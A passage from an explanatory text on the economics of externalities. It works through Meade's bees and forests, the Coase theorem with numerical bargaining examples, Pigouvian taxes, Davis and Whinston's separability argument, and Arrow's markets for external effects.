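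The government cannot get this 20 from the wheat growers the way it got 40 from the beekeepers. If it taxed wheat sales at 20 per cent and gave the money to the foresters, only 88 workers would grow wheat and 132 would grow timber. The region would go from too little timber to too much, and the residents would be slightly worse off than if the government had done nothing. Meade concluded that the subsidy must come from general tax revenue. In this example, the government could charge each of the 220 workers the same small amount, which would not affect what anyone chose to grow.

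If forests dried out the fields instead of watering them, the government would tax timber and could keep the money. Paying it to wheat growers in proportion to their harvest would draw too many workers into wheat.

### Why one budget balances and the other does not

The difference follows from a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler. If a production function has constant returns to scale, then multiplying each input by its marginal product and adding up the results gives exactly the total output. For honey, this means

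x₁ = l₁ × ∂H₁/∂l₁ + c₁ × ∂H₁/∂c₁ + x₂ × ∂H₁/∂x₂.

The symbol ∂H₁/∂l₁ stands for the extra honey from one more unit of labour when the other inputs stay the same, and the other two derivatives are defined in the same way. If every input earns its marginal product, the honey revenue is exactly enough to pay them all. Out of revenue of 100, labour should receive 60 and blossom 40. Since beekeepers pay nothing for blossom, labour receives the whole 100, and the 40 that the tax takes from beekeepers is what the growers should receive.

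For wheat, Euler's theorem applies to H₁(l₁, c₁), which has constant returns without any help from the forests. Labour and capital together therefore account for the whole harvest. The forests' contribution comes on top:

x₂ × H₁ × A′(x₂) = 0.2x₁,

where A′(x₂) is the increase in A from one more unit of timber. The contributions add up to 120 per cent of the harvest, and no way of dividing 100 will pay for them all.

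Scialà (2000), in a note with the same title as Meade's paper, *External Economies and Diseconomies in a Competitive Situation*, argues that both cases belong to a single model with different elasticities, and that the distinction is not relevant for economic analysis. To illustrate the first claim, let the output of the industry that benefits be x₁ = l₁^α × x₂^β, where l₁ is its own labour, x₂ is the other industry's output, and α and β are the elasticities of x₁ with respect to each. If anyone may enter the industry that benefits, then for every 100 of its revenue, the tax on it should be 100(1 − α) and the subsidy to the other industry 100β. General revenue must supply the difference, 100(α + β − 1).

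| Case | α | β | Tax on users | Subsidy to source | From general revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bees and blossom | 0.6 | 0.4 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| An intermediate case | 0.8 | 0.3 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Wheat and rain | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The second claim is harder to accept. Although unpaid factors and atmosphere are two points on a scale rather than separate kinds of thing, a government needs to know where an effect lies on that scale to decide whether to tax the users. In the forest example, a mistaken tax did more harm than having no policy.

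### Scitovsky's and Bator's verdicts

Scitovsky (1954), in *Two Concepts of External Economies*, drew on Meade's mathematics to define direct interdependence, but used Meade's examples as evidence that it seldom arises between firms. Scitovsky called the bees, orchards and forests "somewhat bucolic" and said this was because industry offered hardly any cases. Scitovsky could think of only two: firms that benefit from a pool of workers attracted by other firms, and limited resources that anyone may use free of charge.

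This argument is not convincing. Meade needed examples that were easy to put into a formula, and his choice shows little about how common such effects are. Scitovsky's second exception is also very broad, since it could include fisheries, groundwater and crowded roads.

Francis Bator took a similar view in 1957, writing that the "very pastoral quality" of the bees suggested that such effects were rare. He also called the bees the "stock example", although Medema counts fewer than ten citations of Meade's paper by that time. Economists may have discussed the bees more in class and in conversation than in print.

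A year later, *The Anatomy of Market Failure* (Bator, 1958) offered its own classification. *Ownership externalities* arise when the person who supplies something cannot control who uses it, and they include Meade's unpaid factor. *Technical externalities* come from increasing returns or from things that cannot be built in small units, such as bridges. *Public good externalities* arise when many people consume the same thing at once, as with national defence.

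Bator put atmosphere among the technical externalities, which ownership does not solve. Suppose one more person can cross a bridge without making anyone worse off. Any toll will turn away some people who would have benefited from crossing, but without a toll a private owner cannot pay for the bridge. Similarly, if a forest owner could charge wheat growers a fifth of their sales for rain, wheat would employ 88 workers instead of 100, the same result as with the mistaken wheat tax. A charge for nectar, by contrast, would both reward the fruit growers and stop beekeepers from crowding the orchards. Rain could just as well go into Bator's third group, since all the fields benefit from the same forest at once. Bator accepted that real cases often blend the three types.

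Bator thought technical externalities were much more important than ownership externalities. Medema observes that economists nevertheless came to use the word "externality" mainly for the ownership type and to treat the others as separate kinds of market failure.

### The charge that growers could not make

Meade's remedies depend on an assumption about contracts. In his 1952 paper, he wrote that the unpaid factor exists "simply and solely" because the apple grower cannot charge the beekeeper for the bees' food. He added that if "social-accounting institutions" allowed such a charge, everyone would earn the value of their marginal social product, as in any other competitive industry. But he did not explain what prevented such a charge or why the two sides could not agree on one themselves.

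Bolwig thought the obstacle was technical, and wrote that nobody could appropriate the blossom and sell it. Meade's phrase suggests instead that institutions are missing, which people might be able to create. An effect is *excludable* if its producer can withhold it from those who do not pay. Nectar is at least partly excludable, because a grower can see a row of hives and refuse to have them in the orchard, but bees may fly a mile or more and feed on the neighbours' trees, as Michael Munger writes for Econlib. Rain is much harder to withhold, since a forester cannot keep it off one farm while letting it fall on the next. The assumption that no contract is possible is therefore more plausible for the forests than for the bees, although the bees became the more famous example.

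Meade (1973) returned to the subject two decades later in *The theory of economic externalities*, subtitled "the control of environmental pollution and similar social costs". The book has one chapter on *internalising* externalities, which means making those who cause an effect bear its cost or receive its benefit, and another on government regulation. Medema reports that the economist Andreas Papandreou credits this book, along with Baumol and Oates's, with fixing the link in economists' minds between externalities and practical problems such as pollution.

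Scialà sees the beekeeper and the apple grower as a natural case for bargaining, and thinks Meade's example should have led economists to study how such people coordinate instead of trying to fit them into a model of competitive markets. Medema adds that Meade apparently did not know that many real beekeepers and orchard owners had contracts with each other.

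## The case for private bargaining: Coase, Buchanan and Stubblebine

Meade assumed that apple growers could not charge beekeepers for nectar. Ronald Coase, an English economist then at the University of Virginia, asked what would happen if people who affect one another could make contracts freely.

Coase came to the question through radio. A federal agency handed out American broadcasting frequencies, and in 1951 a law student named Leo Herzel proposed leasing them to the highest bidders instead. But stations on the same or adjoining frequencies interfere with each other, and Medema (2024) shows in *What Happened on Blackstone Avenue?* that Coase still doubted in 1957 whether a market could handle this interference. By 1959 he had decided that it could, as long as stations held legal rights they could sell to one another. The following year he extended the argument to smoke, noise and stray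 cattle.

### Harm in both directions

One of Coase's examples was an English lawsuit of 1879. A London confectioner had been pounding ingredients with large mortars for decades. A doctor whose garden backed onto the kitchen then built a consulting room against its wall. The noise kept him from listening to patients' chests, and he won a court order against the machinery.

Coase argued that the court order harmed the confectioner, just as the confectioner had harmed the doctor. The conflict arose, he said, only because both men wanted to use the same spot in incompatible ways. He thought economists, who had been asking how to restrain the person who does the harm, should instead ask which of the two harms is more serious.

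In the 1959 version, which Medema quotes, Coase supposed that working elsewhere would cost the doctor $200 and that losing the use of the machinery would cost the confectioner $100. If the doctor has the right to quiet, he will not sell it for less than $200 and the confectioner will not pay more than $100, so the machinery stops. If the confectioner has the right to make noise, the doctor can buy him out for between $100 and $200, and the machinery also stops. If the two costs were reversed, the machinery would keep running whoever had won the case.

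In another lawsuit, a man's chimneys, which had worked for decades, began to fill his rooms with smoke after his neighbours raised their wall and stacked timber on their roof. A jury awarded him £40. The appeal judges reversed the verdict, reasoning that he caused the nuisance himself by lighting fires. Coase thought that both sides had caused it, since removing either the wall or the fires would have stopped the smoke.

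This argument is about costs, not blame, and Coase set aside questions of equity. Someone may still believe that the person who was there first, or the person who only wants to breathe, has the better moral claim.

### The cattle and the crops

An *entitlement* is the legal right that determines who must pay whom if the parties reach no agreement. To find out what difference it makes, Coase imagined a cattle-raiser and a crop farmer on neighbouring land with no fence between them. One steer destroys 1 ton of crops a year, two destroy 3, three destroy 6 and four destroy 10. A ton sells for $1, and a fence would cost $9 a year.

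Coase did not say what the cattle earn. Suppose the first steer adds $5 to the cattle-raiser's income before any payment for crop damage, the second $4, the third $2, the fourth $1, and a fifth nothing.

| Steers | Earnings from cattle | Crop loss | Cattle-raiser's income if liable | Income if not liable, with the farmer's largest payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 13 |
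| 2 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 15 |
| 3 | 11 | 6 | 5 | 14 |
| 4 | 12 | 10 (or a fence for 9) | 3 | 12 |

A cattle-raiser who is liable for crop damage pays for the lost crops, or for a fence once that is cheaper. Profit is then highest with two steers, because a third would earn $2 and add $3 to the compensation owed.

If the cattle-raiser is not liable, the farmer expects four steers and will have to spend $9 on a fence. With three steers the farmer would lose only $6, and so would pay up to $3 for that reduction. The farmer would also pay up to $6 for a herd of two, $8 for a herd of one and $9 for no cattle. The last column adds these amounts to the earnings. It is $9 higher than the column before it in every row, so the same herd of two is best.

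The third steer costs the cattle-raiser $3 whether or not the law makes them liable for crop damage. A liable cattle-raiser pays the farmer $3. One who is not liable gives up the $3 that the farmer would have paid to keep the herd at two, which is the same loss as paying $3.

The farmer need not pay the full $6. Going from four steers to two costs the cattle-raiser $3, so any payment between $3 and $6 leaves both better off. If the farmer expected three steers rather than four, the total payment would be smaller, but keeping the third steer would still cost the cattle-raiser $3 in lost payment. Coase granted that a cattle-raiser might enlarge the herd just to raise the price of reducing it, but dismissed this as a bargaining tactic before the agreement.

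Bargaining can also improve the outcome when the cattle-raiser is fully liable. Suppose a field's crop is worth $12 and costs $10 to grow, and the cattle trample $3 of it. The farmer sells $9 of crops, collects $3 in damages and still makes $2, so he goes on planting. But growing the crop now takes $10 of effort and yields only $9 of food. The cattle-raiser would pay up to $3 for the field to lie empty, and the farmer would accept anything above $2. The two might also agree on a hardier crop. Compensation alone gives the farmer no reason to consider either change, because it makes him indifferent to the damage.

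Coase concluded that a right to do something harmful, such as making smoke, is a factor of production, like land or fertiliser. The cost of using the right is whatever other people lose, and trade can move the right to the person who values it most.

### Efficiency and invariance

In the factory example, the owner gains 12q − q² from q units of output and the neighbour loses 4q. Joint surplus is largest at 4 units. The table shows what the two can agree on under each entitlement using a *side payment*, which is money one party pays another to change the other's behaviour.

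| | Factory may pollute | Neighbour may forbid it |
|---|---|---|
| Output without agreement | 6 | 0 |
| Output with agreement | 4 | 4 |
| Side payment | 4 to 8, from neighbour to owner | 16 to 32, from owner to neighbour |
| Owner's final payoff | 36 to 40 | 0 to 16 |
| Neighbour's final payoff | −24 to −20 | 0 to 16 |
| Joint surplus | 16 | 16 |

If the factory may pollute, cutting output from 6 to 4 costs the owner 4 and saves the neighbour 8. If the neighbour may forbid all output, permission to produce 4 units is worth 32 to the owner and costs the neighbour 16. Output is 4 in both cases, but if the two split the gain from a deal equally, the neighbour pays 6 under the first rule and receives 24 under the second. The entitlement is therefore worth 30 to the neighbour.

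Deryugina, Moore and Tol (2021) give a short general proof in *Environmental Applications of the Coase Theorem*. Applied to the factory, it runs as follows. Let the neighbour make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer of an output q and a payment T from the owner, where a negative T means that the neighbour pays. The owner must do at least as well by accepting as by refusing, a condition known as the *participation constraint*:

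12q − q² − T ≥ r.

Here r is what the owner gets by refusing, which is 36 if the factory may pollute and 0 if the neighbour may forbid it. The neighbour asks for as much as the owner will stand, so T = 12q − q² − r, and the neighbour's own payoff is

T − 4q = (12q − q² − 4q) − r.

The part in brackets is joint surplus. Since r does not depend on q, the neighbour does best by choosing the output that maximises joint surplus. That output is 4 whatever r is. Only the payment changes, with the neighbour receiving 32 in one case and paying 4 in the other. If the owner made the offer instead, the neighbour would receive 16 in the first case and pay 8 in the second, which are the opposite ends of the payment ranges.

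Following Medema, Deryugina and colleagues separate two claims in the Coase theorem. The efficiency claim is that the parties will agree on an efficient outcome. The invariance claim is that they will agree on the same outcome whoever holds the entitlement.

The efficiency claim requires that the entitlement be clear and open to sale, and that courts enforce the agreement. The parties must also know each other's payoffs and pursue their own interests, and reaching an agreement must cost nothing. The invariance claim also requires that there be only one efficient outcome, and that what an effect is worth to someone not depend on how rich they are or whether they already own the right. People who demand more to give up quiet than they would have paid to obtain it violate the ownership condition, even if their wealth never changes.

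### When wealth changes the outcome

The factory's neighbour has so far valued each unit of damage at 4 regardless of income. Suppose instead that the neighbour has 44 in money and would pay a tenth of what they currently hold to avoid one more unit of smoke.

If the factory may pollute, the neighbour can pay the owner 4 to cut output from 6 to 4. The neighbour then has 40 left and puts the marginal harm from smoke at 4 per unit, which equals the owner's marginal profit. If the neighbour may forbid smoke, the owner can pay 16 for permission to produce 3 units. The neighbour then has 60 and puts the marginal harm at 6 per unit, again equal to the owner's marginal profit. Both outcomes are Pareto efficient because no further trade would help both parties, but output differs. However the two split the gains from trade, output is at least 4 when the factory holds the entitlement and below 3.8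 when the neighbour does.

The entitlement is a form of wealth, and a richer neighbour buys more clean air. Bargaining therefore leads to the same level of pollution regardless of who holds the entitlement, but only if preferences are *quasi-linear*, meaning that a person's utility is the value of the good plus the amount of money they have, so extra money never changes what the good is worth to them. In *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges*, Lü (2025) credits this result to Leonid Hurwicz. The condition is reasonable for two firms that care only about profit. It is much less reasonable for a poor household living next to a refinery, because the household may be unable to pay much for clean air but would ask a high price to give it up.

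James Buchanan, Coase's colleague at Virginia, and Craig Stubblebine claimed in 1962 that Coase's reasoning applied only to harm between firms, because nobody can compare the utilities of different consumers. *Why markets do not fail. Buchanan on voluntary cooperation and externalities* (Marciano, 2010) reports Coase's reply to Buchanan that he did not see why consumers should require "any substantial change in the analysis". Coase was right about efficiency, since two consumers can trade until no further trade would benefit both, without anyone comparing their utilities. But wealth effects matter more for consumers than for firms, so invariance (the same outcome whoever holds the legal right) is less secure for them.

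### Which externalities are worth removing

At the efficient output the neighbour still loses 16. In *Externality*, Buchanan and Stubblebine (1962) defined which effects call for any change. They called an externality *Pareto-relevant* if changing the activity could make the affected party better off without making the acting party worse off.

For the factory, this comes down to comparing two sums. The neighbour would pay up to 4 to prevent one more unit, and the owner would give up the last bit of output for 12 − 2q. The externality is Pareto-relevant when the first sum is larger:

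4 > 12 − 2q, or q > 4.

The fifth unit earns the owner 3, which is less than the damage it does, so the neighbour can pay the owner not to make it and still gain. The neighbour would lose by buying out the fourth unit, because it earns the owner 5. If the factory could make only 3 units, it would do 12 of damage a year, but none of that damage would be worth preventing.

The test works the same way for benefits. The economics blog Knowledge Problem gives the example of a gardener whose flowers delight passers-by. A neighbour who values more flowers at $20 might offer the gardener that much to plant them. If the gardener would need $50, the benefit to passers-by is real but not Pareto-relevant, and a subsidy large enough to change the garden would cost more than the extra flowers were worth.

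Pigou had held that a gap between private and social product creates a prima facie case for intervention. Buchanan and Stubblebine disagreed, in a passage that Knowledge Problem reprints, because externalities can remain when nobody has anything left to gain from trade. They also complained that Pigou's terms focused on the person who acts and neglected the person affected, though any bargain needs both. Their test of whether an externality is Pareto-relevant, meaning that gains from trade remain, is sound but hard for an outsider to apply. To apply it to the smoke, a regulator must find out the owner's profit and the neighbour's loss, the same facts needed to set Pigou's tax.

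In a letter that Marciano quotes, Coase objected to the suggestion that he had been discussing an "externality relationship". He saw the right to make noise or smells as an ordinary factor of production, which needed no special theory.

### Taxes and bargains together

Coase argued against corrective taxes with an example. A factory's smoke does $100 of damage a year to nearby residents. A device costing $90 a year would stop the smoke, but the residents could avoid the damage by moving or taking precautions, at a cost equivalent to $40 a year. With a tax of $100, the owner installs the device. This is better than letting the damage continue, but it costs $50 a year more than if the residents had adjusted.

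A defender of Pigou can answer that the right tax is zero, because it equals the harm at the efficient arrangement, where the residents have left and the smoke harms nobody. Coase conceded that a tax based on the true loss in production would avoid the problem, but could not imagine how a government would collect the data. Taxing the measured damage does not help, because that damage depends on where people live. Once the device is running, the air is clean and the residents have no reason to leave. As long as they stay, the owner would owe $100 without the device. The costly arrangement is therefore a Nash equilibrium. A bargain could end it, since the owner would save $90 if the residents left and they would leave for anything over $40.

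Buchanan and Stubblebine had a different worry, which was that the parties might bargain after the government had already imposed the right tax. Return to the factory and its tax of 4 per unit. The tax alone brings output down to the efficient 4 units. But the neighbour still loses 4 on every unit, and the owner's profit on the last ones is now small. After tax, the owner makes 16 from 4 units and 12 from 2 units. The neighbour would save 8 if output fell from 4 to 2, so the two can agree on this reduction for a payment between 4 and 8. They stop at 2 because the owner's marginal profit after tax then equals the neighbour's marginal loss:

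12 − 2q − 4 = 4, or q = 2.

| | No tax, no bargain | Tax only | Bargain only | Tax and bargain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Owner's gain before tax | 36 | 32 | 32 | 20 |
| Neighbour's loss | 24 | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Tax revenue | 0 | 16 | 0 | 8 |
| Joint surplus, including revenue | 12 | 16 | 16 | 12 |

Either remedy works alone, but using both is no better than doing nothing. The owner and the neighbour gain 4 from their deal, but the treasury, which has no part in the negotiation, loses 8 in revenue. In effect, the owner faces the cost of the smoke twice, as a tax and as a forgone side payment.

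Ralph Turvey, who developed the argument in 1963, pointed out that the problem comes from taxing one party without compensating the other. If the neighbour received the 4 per unit, cutting output would no longer save the two parties any money between them, so they would have less reason to make the deal. But a fully compensated neighbour has no reason to dry the washing indoors, just as the compensated farmer had no reason to leave the field empty. William Baumol, who defended Pigou's tax in 1972, conceded that with only a few parties it could be "too much of a good thing", and based his case on harms that affect large numbers of people.

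MacKenzie and Ohndorf (2015) found an exception to the warning. In *Coasean Bargaining in the Presence of Pigouvian Taxation*, the two sides must fight over the entitlement before they bargain, for instance through lawsuits or lobbying. Whoever spends more wins the entitlement, and neither side gets its money back.

We can apply their model to the factory, assuming that all bargaining gains are split equally. Without a tax, the owner ends up with 38 after winning the entitlement and 8 after losing it, while the neighbour ends up with 8 after winning and −22 after losing. Each therefore has 30 at stake. When two rivals have equal stakes, their combined spending in this kind of contest equals the whole prize on average, so they spend 30 to secure a joint surplus of 16. A tax of 4 lowers each stake, and their total spending, to 16. The tax still reduces joint surplus by 4 because it makes output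 too low, but it saves 14 in legal fees. This result depends on the fight being pure waste and on the entitlement being open to capture. Buchanan and Stubblebine's warning still applies where the law is already settled.

### A world with transaction costs

*Transaction costs* are the costs of finding the other parties, negotiating, and enforcing an agreement. Coase spent about two-thirds of his article on a world where such costs exist, and called the assumption that there are none "very unrealistic".

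Suppose that any agreement between the factory and the neighbour costs 5 in lawyers' fees. If the factory may pollute, an agreement would add only 4 to joint surplus, so the parties leave output at 6 and joint surplus at 12. If the neighbour may forbid smoke, an agreement would add 16, so they pay the fee, settle on 4 units and keep 11. The entitlement now determines both output and joint surplus, and the polluter's right gives a slightly better result. If the fee were 20, the parties would not bargain under either rule, and joint surplus would be 12 if the factory may pollute and zero if the neighbour may forbid smoke.

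Small transaction costs can also make invariance fail. Suppose each unit by which the parties change output costs 1 to negotiate and check. If the factory may pollute, they reduce output from 6 until the next reduction would save less than it costs, which leaves 4.5 units. If the neighbour may forbid smoke, they raise output from zero and stop at 3.5. Medema stresses this because many textbooks state the theorem for "low" transaction costs. Coase made a similar slip in 1959, when he wrote that people would negotiate if it was worth the cost and then claimed that the result did not depend on the court's decision. Friends who read the article pressed him on such points, and Medema credits them with much of the attention Coase gave to transaction costs in 1960.

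When bargaining is expensive, Coase saw several alternatives. One firm could buy both properties and settle the conflict itself. A single owner of the factory and the house next door, for example, would choose 4 units without negotiating. But running a firm also costs money, and no firm could take over everyone affected by a city's smoke. The government could regulate directly, with powers that no firm has, but it is open to political pressure and its general rules will fit some cases badly. People could also leave the harm alone if every remedy would cost more than it saved.

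The courts matter too, because their decisions may be final in practice. Coase took up Pigou's example of rabbits that overrun the land next door. Since a case of 1597, English judges had held that someone who keeps rabbits is not liable for what they eat on other people's land, because rabbits are wild animals and the neighbour may kill them. Coase thought this rule was too rigid, and would have objected equally to one that always made the keeper pay. He preferred the ordinary law of nuisance, under which judges can weigh how useful an activity is against the harm it does. Judges must then estimate costs and benefits, a task Pigou had given to officials, and Coase did not expect them always to get it right.

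Coase was therefore less hostile to government than his reputation suggests. He believed economists overrated regulation, but added that this belief did not show where regulation should stop. He thought regulation was especially likely to help with smoke that affects many people, since they would find it hardest to bargain. In his 1991 Nobel lecture, which Deryugina and colleagues quote, he valued the theorem mainly as an argument against Pigou's system. If transacting is free, as standard theory assumed, Pigou's taxes are unnecessary. His advice was "let us study the world of positive transaction costs".

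### How the argument became a theorem

Coase's article contains no theorem, proof or equation. George Stigler coined the name "Coase theorem" in a 1966 textbook. He is also the source of the legend that Coase converted some twenty sceptical Chicago economists in one evening, at a dinner at the home of Aaron Director, who edited the journal that published the article. Medema doubts that they needed so much converting and thinks it is unclear which version of the result they accepted.

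Stigler wrote that "under perfect competition private and social costs will be equal", as Lü quotes it from a later edition. This is an odd summary, because the cattle-raiser and the farmer may sell their meat and crops in competitive markets, but each has only one possible partner for a deal about the damage. Kahn's market price for air had the same problem.

No single wording of the Coase theorem has won general acceptance, and economists still disagree about how useful it is. Deryugina and colleagues compared environmental economics textbooks and found that six treated the theorem as a curiosity, eight treated it as useful in limited circumstances, and three presented bargaining as a workable policy. Another objection is that the theorem's efficiency claim is true by definition, so experiments and real disputes can test how well people bargain but not the claim itself.

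Suppose a factory and its neighbour fail to make a deal that would have helped both. If "transaction costs" means anything that stops people from making worthwhile deals, then they must have been present, and no failure could ever count against the Coase theorem. Buchanan came close to this position in 1959. According to Marciano, he argued that people will agree to remove any nuisance that really wastes resources, and that if they do not agree, the economist's belief that there was waste was "wrongly conceived".

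Defining transaction costs by the list in Coase's article avoids the tautology. An observer can measure the costs of finding the other parties, negotiating, writing a contract and checking that people keep to it without first knowing whether they reached a deal. But under this narrower definition, the efficiency claim may be false. Two people might bargain at no cost and still fail to agree because each conceals what the deal is worth to them. The invariance claim is not a tautology under either definition, since wealth effects can make it false even when the parties have realized every available gain.

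Lü's attempt at a formal proof ran into the same problem. The model has a finite number of people who own a finite number of indivisible things, rank all possible bundles, and trade in pairs whenever both gain. Invariance fails because if there is one object that everybody wants and nothing to exchange for it, whoever has it first will keep it. This failure tells us little about Coase's cases, where people could pay each other in money.

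Efficiency can fail when a beneficial exchange needs more than two people. Suppose Ann has a book and wants Cara's lamp, Cara wants Ben's chair, and Ben wants Ann's book. No two of them have a swap that both would accept, so trade in pairs never starts, although a three-way exchange would give everyone what they want. Lü rules out such cases by assuming "ideal exchanges", meaning that any rearrangement that would help at least one person and hurt nobody takes place. The theorem then follows in a few lines, and Lü admits that the proof "seems almost tautological". The obstacle cannot arise between two parties, because any change that helps both is a trade between them, but in a larger group somebody has to notice the deal and bring the others into it. The assumption of ideal exchanges removes the need to discover whom to deal with, which was the first item on Coase's list of transaction costs.

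## Whether the right prices exist: Davis and Whinston, Arrow, Starrett

Coase's cattle-raiser and farmer could talk to each other, but in 1962 Otto Davis and Andrew Whinston studied two firms that harm each other and must each choose an output without knowing the other's choice. Their article, *Externalities, Welfare, and the Theory of Games*, was the first to treat an externality as a game between two firms. They concluded that whether a corrective tax works depends on the form of the firms' costs.

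### Separable costs

Let q₁ and q₂ be the outputs of two firms that sell at a price they cannot influence. Firm 1's costs are *separable* if

C₁(q₁, q₂) = A₁(q₁) + B₁(q₂).

Firm 2's output then changes firm 1's total cost, through B₁, but firm 1's cost of producing one more unit depends only on q₁. Firm 1's best output is therefore the same whatever firm 2 does, so it is a dominant strategy. The two factories that did each other 4 of damage per unit were an example. Each produced 6 units and made a profit of 12, although each would have made 16 if both had produced 4.

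In such a prisoner's dilemma a mere promise to hold back would not help, because each owner would gain by breaking it.

Merger is one solution. A single owner would make 32 from the two factories instead of 24, and there would be no agreement to break. The owners therefore have a reason to merge without government prompting. Coase's reservation about the cost of running a larger firm still applies. A merged firm might also become large enough to raise the price of its product by producing less, which would replace one inefficiency with another.

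A tax works here too. Each unit one factory makes does 4 of damage to the other, however much the other makes, so the government can set a tax of 4 per unit without knowing the victim's output. According to the economist David Montgomery's working paper *Separability, Externalities, and Competitive Equilibrium* (1974), Allen Kneese and Blair Bower argued in 1968 that separability makes corrective taxes particularly simple to calculate.

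### When each firm's best output depends on the other's

Now suppose that both firms sell at a price of 12, and that their costs are

C₁ = q₁² + 0.5q₁q₂ and C₂ = q₂² + 0.5q₁q₂.

Each unit that firm 2 produces now adds 0.5 to firm 1's marginal cost. Firm 1's profit is largest when

12 − 2q₁ − 0.5q₂ = 0, or q₁ = 6 − 0.25q₂.

It should produce 6 units if firm 2 is closed but only 4.5 if firm 2 produces 6, so it has no dominant strategy.

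Davis and Whinston thought this made the outcome indeterminate and raised the possibility that no equilibrium exists. Jetzer, in *On Internalizing Externalities*, quotes them as seeing "no a priori method for determining the outputs" that the firms would select. They wrote that a government would need to know the managers' psychology and taste for risk to predict those outputs. Without that prediction, it cannot work out the right tax.

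The example does not support this. Neither firm will produce more than 6, its best output when the other produces nothing. Firm 1 can work this out about firm 2, so it will not produce less than 4.5. Firm 2 can work that out, so it will not produce more than 6 − 0.25 × 4.5 = 4.875. Each step leaves a range a quarter as wide as the one before, and the only output that remains after every step is 4.8 for each firm, which is the Nash equilibrium. The firms would also get there without this reasoning if each chose its best response every month to what the other had produced the month before.

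At 4.8 units each firm makes 23.04, or 46.08 together. Their joint surplus is

12(q₁ + q₂) − q₁² − q₂² − q₁q₂,

which is largest, at 48, when both produce 4. A tax of 2 per unit changes firm 1's condition to 10 − 2q₁ − 0.5q₂ = 0, and firm 2's in the same way, so both produce 4. What the firms lose without separability is a dominant strategy, not an equilibrium.

The government's task becomes harder, because one more unit from firm 1 now raises firm 2's costs by 0.5q₂, which depends on how much firm 2 is producing. But the government could set the tax equal to the marginal damage it observes, wait for the firms to adjust, and measure again, without calculating the equilibrium in advance.

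| Tax per unit | Output of each firm | Marginal damage observed | Joint surplus, including revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 46.08 |
| 2.4 | 3.84 | 1.92 | 47.92 |
| 1.92 | 4.032 | 2.016 | 48.00 (rounded) |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 48 |

The first correction overshoots slightly, and by the second the firms have almost reached the best output.

Stanislaw Wellisz answered Davis and Whinston in 1964 with a general proof that a determinate system of taxes and subsidies exists even when costs are not separable. Davis and Whinston replied two years later that the differential equations in his proof have no general method of solution. Jetzer notes that this does not invalidate the proof. An equation can have a solution even if no general method will find it, and in the example above trial and error is enough to find one.

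Separability matters more for compensation. The 1974 working paper reports a result by James Marchand and Keith Russell that certain liability rules lead to a Pareto-efficient outcome if and only if externalities are separable. The two examples show why. Suppose each firm must pay the other for all the damage it does. In the separable case, firm 1 receives 4q₂, which cancels its loss, and pays 4q₁, so it cuts its output to 4. In the non-separable case, each firm owes the other 0.5q₁q₂, so the payments cancel at every pair of outputs and the firms go on producing 4.8 each, as they would without liability.

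Davis and Whinston's argument is stronger when the firms harm each other a great deal. Suppose 3 replaces 0.5 in both cost functions, so that firm 1's best output is 6 − 1.5q₂, or zero if that is negative. The game now has three equilibria. Both firms may produce 2.4, for a joint surplus of only 11.52, or either one may produce 6 while the other stays closed, for a joint surplus of 36. Closing one firm is the best possible arrangement, but the costs don't determine which one. If each firm expects the other to close, both produce 6 and each loses 72. A government could settle the matter by taxing one firm heavily enough to keep it shut, and a merger or a side payment could also settle it, but in each case someone has to choose which firm closes.

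### How much separability leaves

Davis and Whinston's good case rests on an odd assumption. Suppose a firm spends q² to produce q units, and a neighbour's smoke adds 8 to its costs however much it produces. Producing 2 units then costs 12 and producing 1 unit costs 9. But a firm that closes spends nothing. The average cost of closing and of producing 2 units is therefore 6, less than the 9 it costs to produce the 1 unit halfway between them.

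Costs are *convex* if producing a quantity halfway between two others never costs more than the average of the two. The firm's costs are not convex, because they jump from zero to 8 when it opens. *Separability, Externalities, and Competitive Equilibrium* shows that every production function that gives rise to separable externalities has a non-convex part of this sort. Making the firm's costs convex while still letting it close would require reducing the 8 to zero, which would eliminate the externality.

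Montgomery (1976), in *Separability and vanishing externalities*, concluded that Davis and Whinston had been too optimistic even about the separable case. Montgomery argued that the assumptions under which taxes and negotiations work properly rule out externalities "in any observable situation". William Baumol took up the same question that year in *It Takes Two to Tango, or Sind "Separable Externalities" Überhaupt Möglich?* (the German means "are separable externalities possible at all?").

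Montgomery's conclusion is a little too strong, because it applies only to harm that a firm can escape by closing, such as the cost of rewashing sheets. Smoke that corrodes a building's roof does the same damage whether or not the owner runs a business inside. Separable harm of this kind can exist, but most of the ways one firm harms another are not separable.

In Meade's model, the wheat harvest is H₁(l₁, c₁) × A(x₂), where A is the atmosphere, here rain, that the forests create. Because the rain multiplies what another worker can produce, Davis and Whinston classed this as a case without dominance. Jetzer disagreed and called such cases "weakly separable". The argument is that rain multiplies H₁ by the same positive amount under every plan, so more rain raises the payoff but doesn't change how the plans rank.

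This is correct for the size of the harvest but not for profit, because the rain does not multiply the wage bill. Suppose a farmer's field brings in 20√l × A from l workers, each of whom costs 1. Profit is highest with 100 workers when A is 1, but with 121 when A is 1.1. Davis and Whinston were therefore right that the wheat grower has no dominant strategy. But this does not make the outcome uncertain, because the forests affect the wheat and not the other way round. The foresters can choose their best output without considering wheat, and the farmer only has to look at the rain before hiring.

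### One market for each effect on each person

Taxes are a substitute for missing prices. In his 1969 paper on markets and their alternatives, Arrow asked what a complete set of prices would look like if people could trade external effects as they trade ordinary goods. Suppose there are n people and m goods, and let x_ik be the amount of good k that person i consumes. If this affects person j, Arrow also labels it x_jik, meaning i's consumption of good k as j experiences it. Person j's utility then depends only on quantities whose first subscript is j. An economy with 100 people and 10 goods has 100² × 10 = 100,000 of these personal commodities.

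Each has its own price, p_jik, which is what j would pay for one more unit of good k in i's hands. If q_k is the ordinary price of the good, efficiency requires that

p_1ik + p_2ik + … + p_nik = q_k.

Suppose Ann can buy trees for 30 each and values one more at 40 − 2t when she has planted t of them. On her own, she plants 5. Her neighbour Ben values every tree at 8, and Cara, who lives further away, values every tree at 2. If Ben and Cara pay her those amounts for each tree, a tree costs Ann only 20 and she plants 10. The three personal prices, 20, 8 and 2, then add up to the 30 that a tree costs. A harmful effect has a negative price. For example, the factory owner would pay the neighbour 4 for each unit of smoke.

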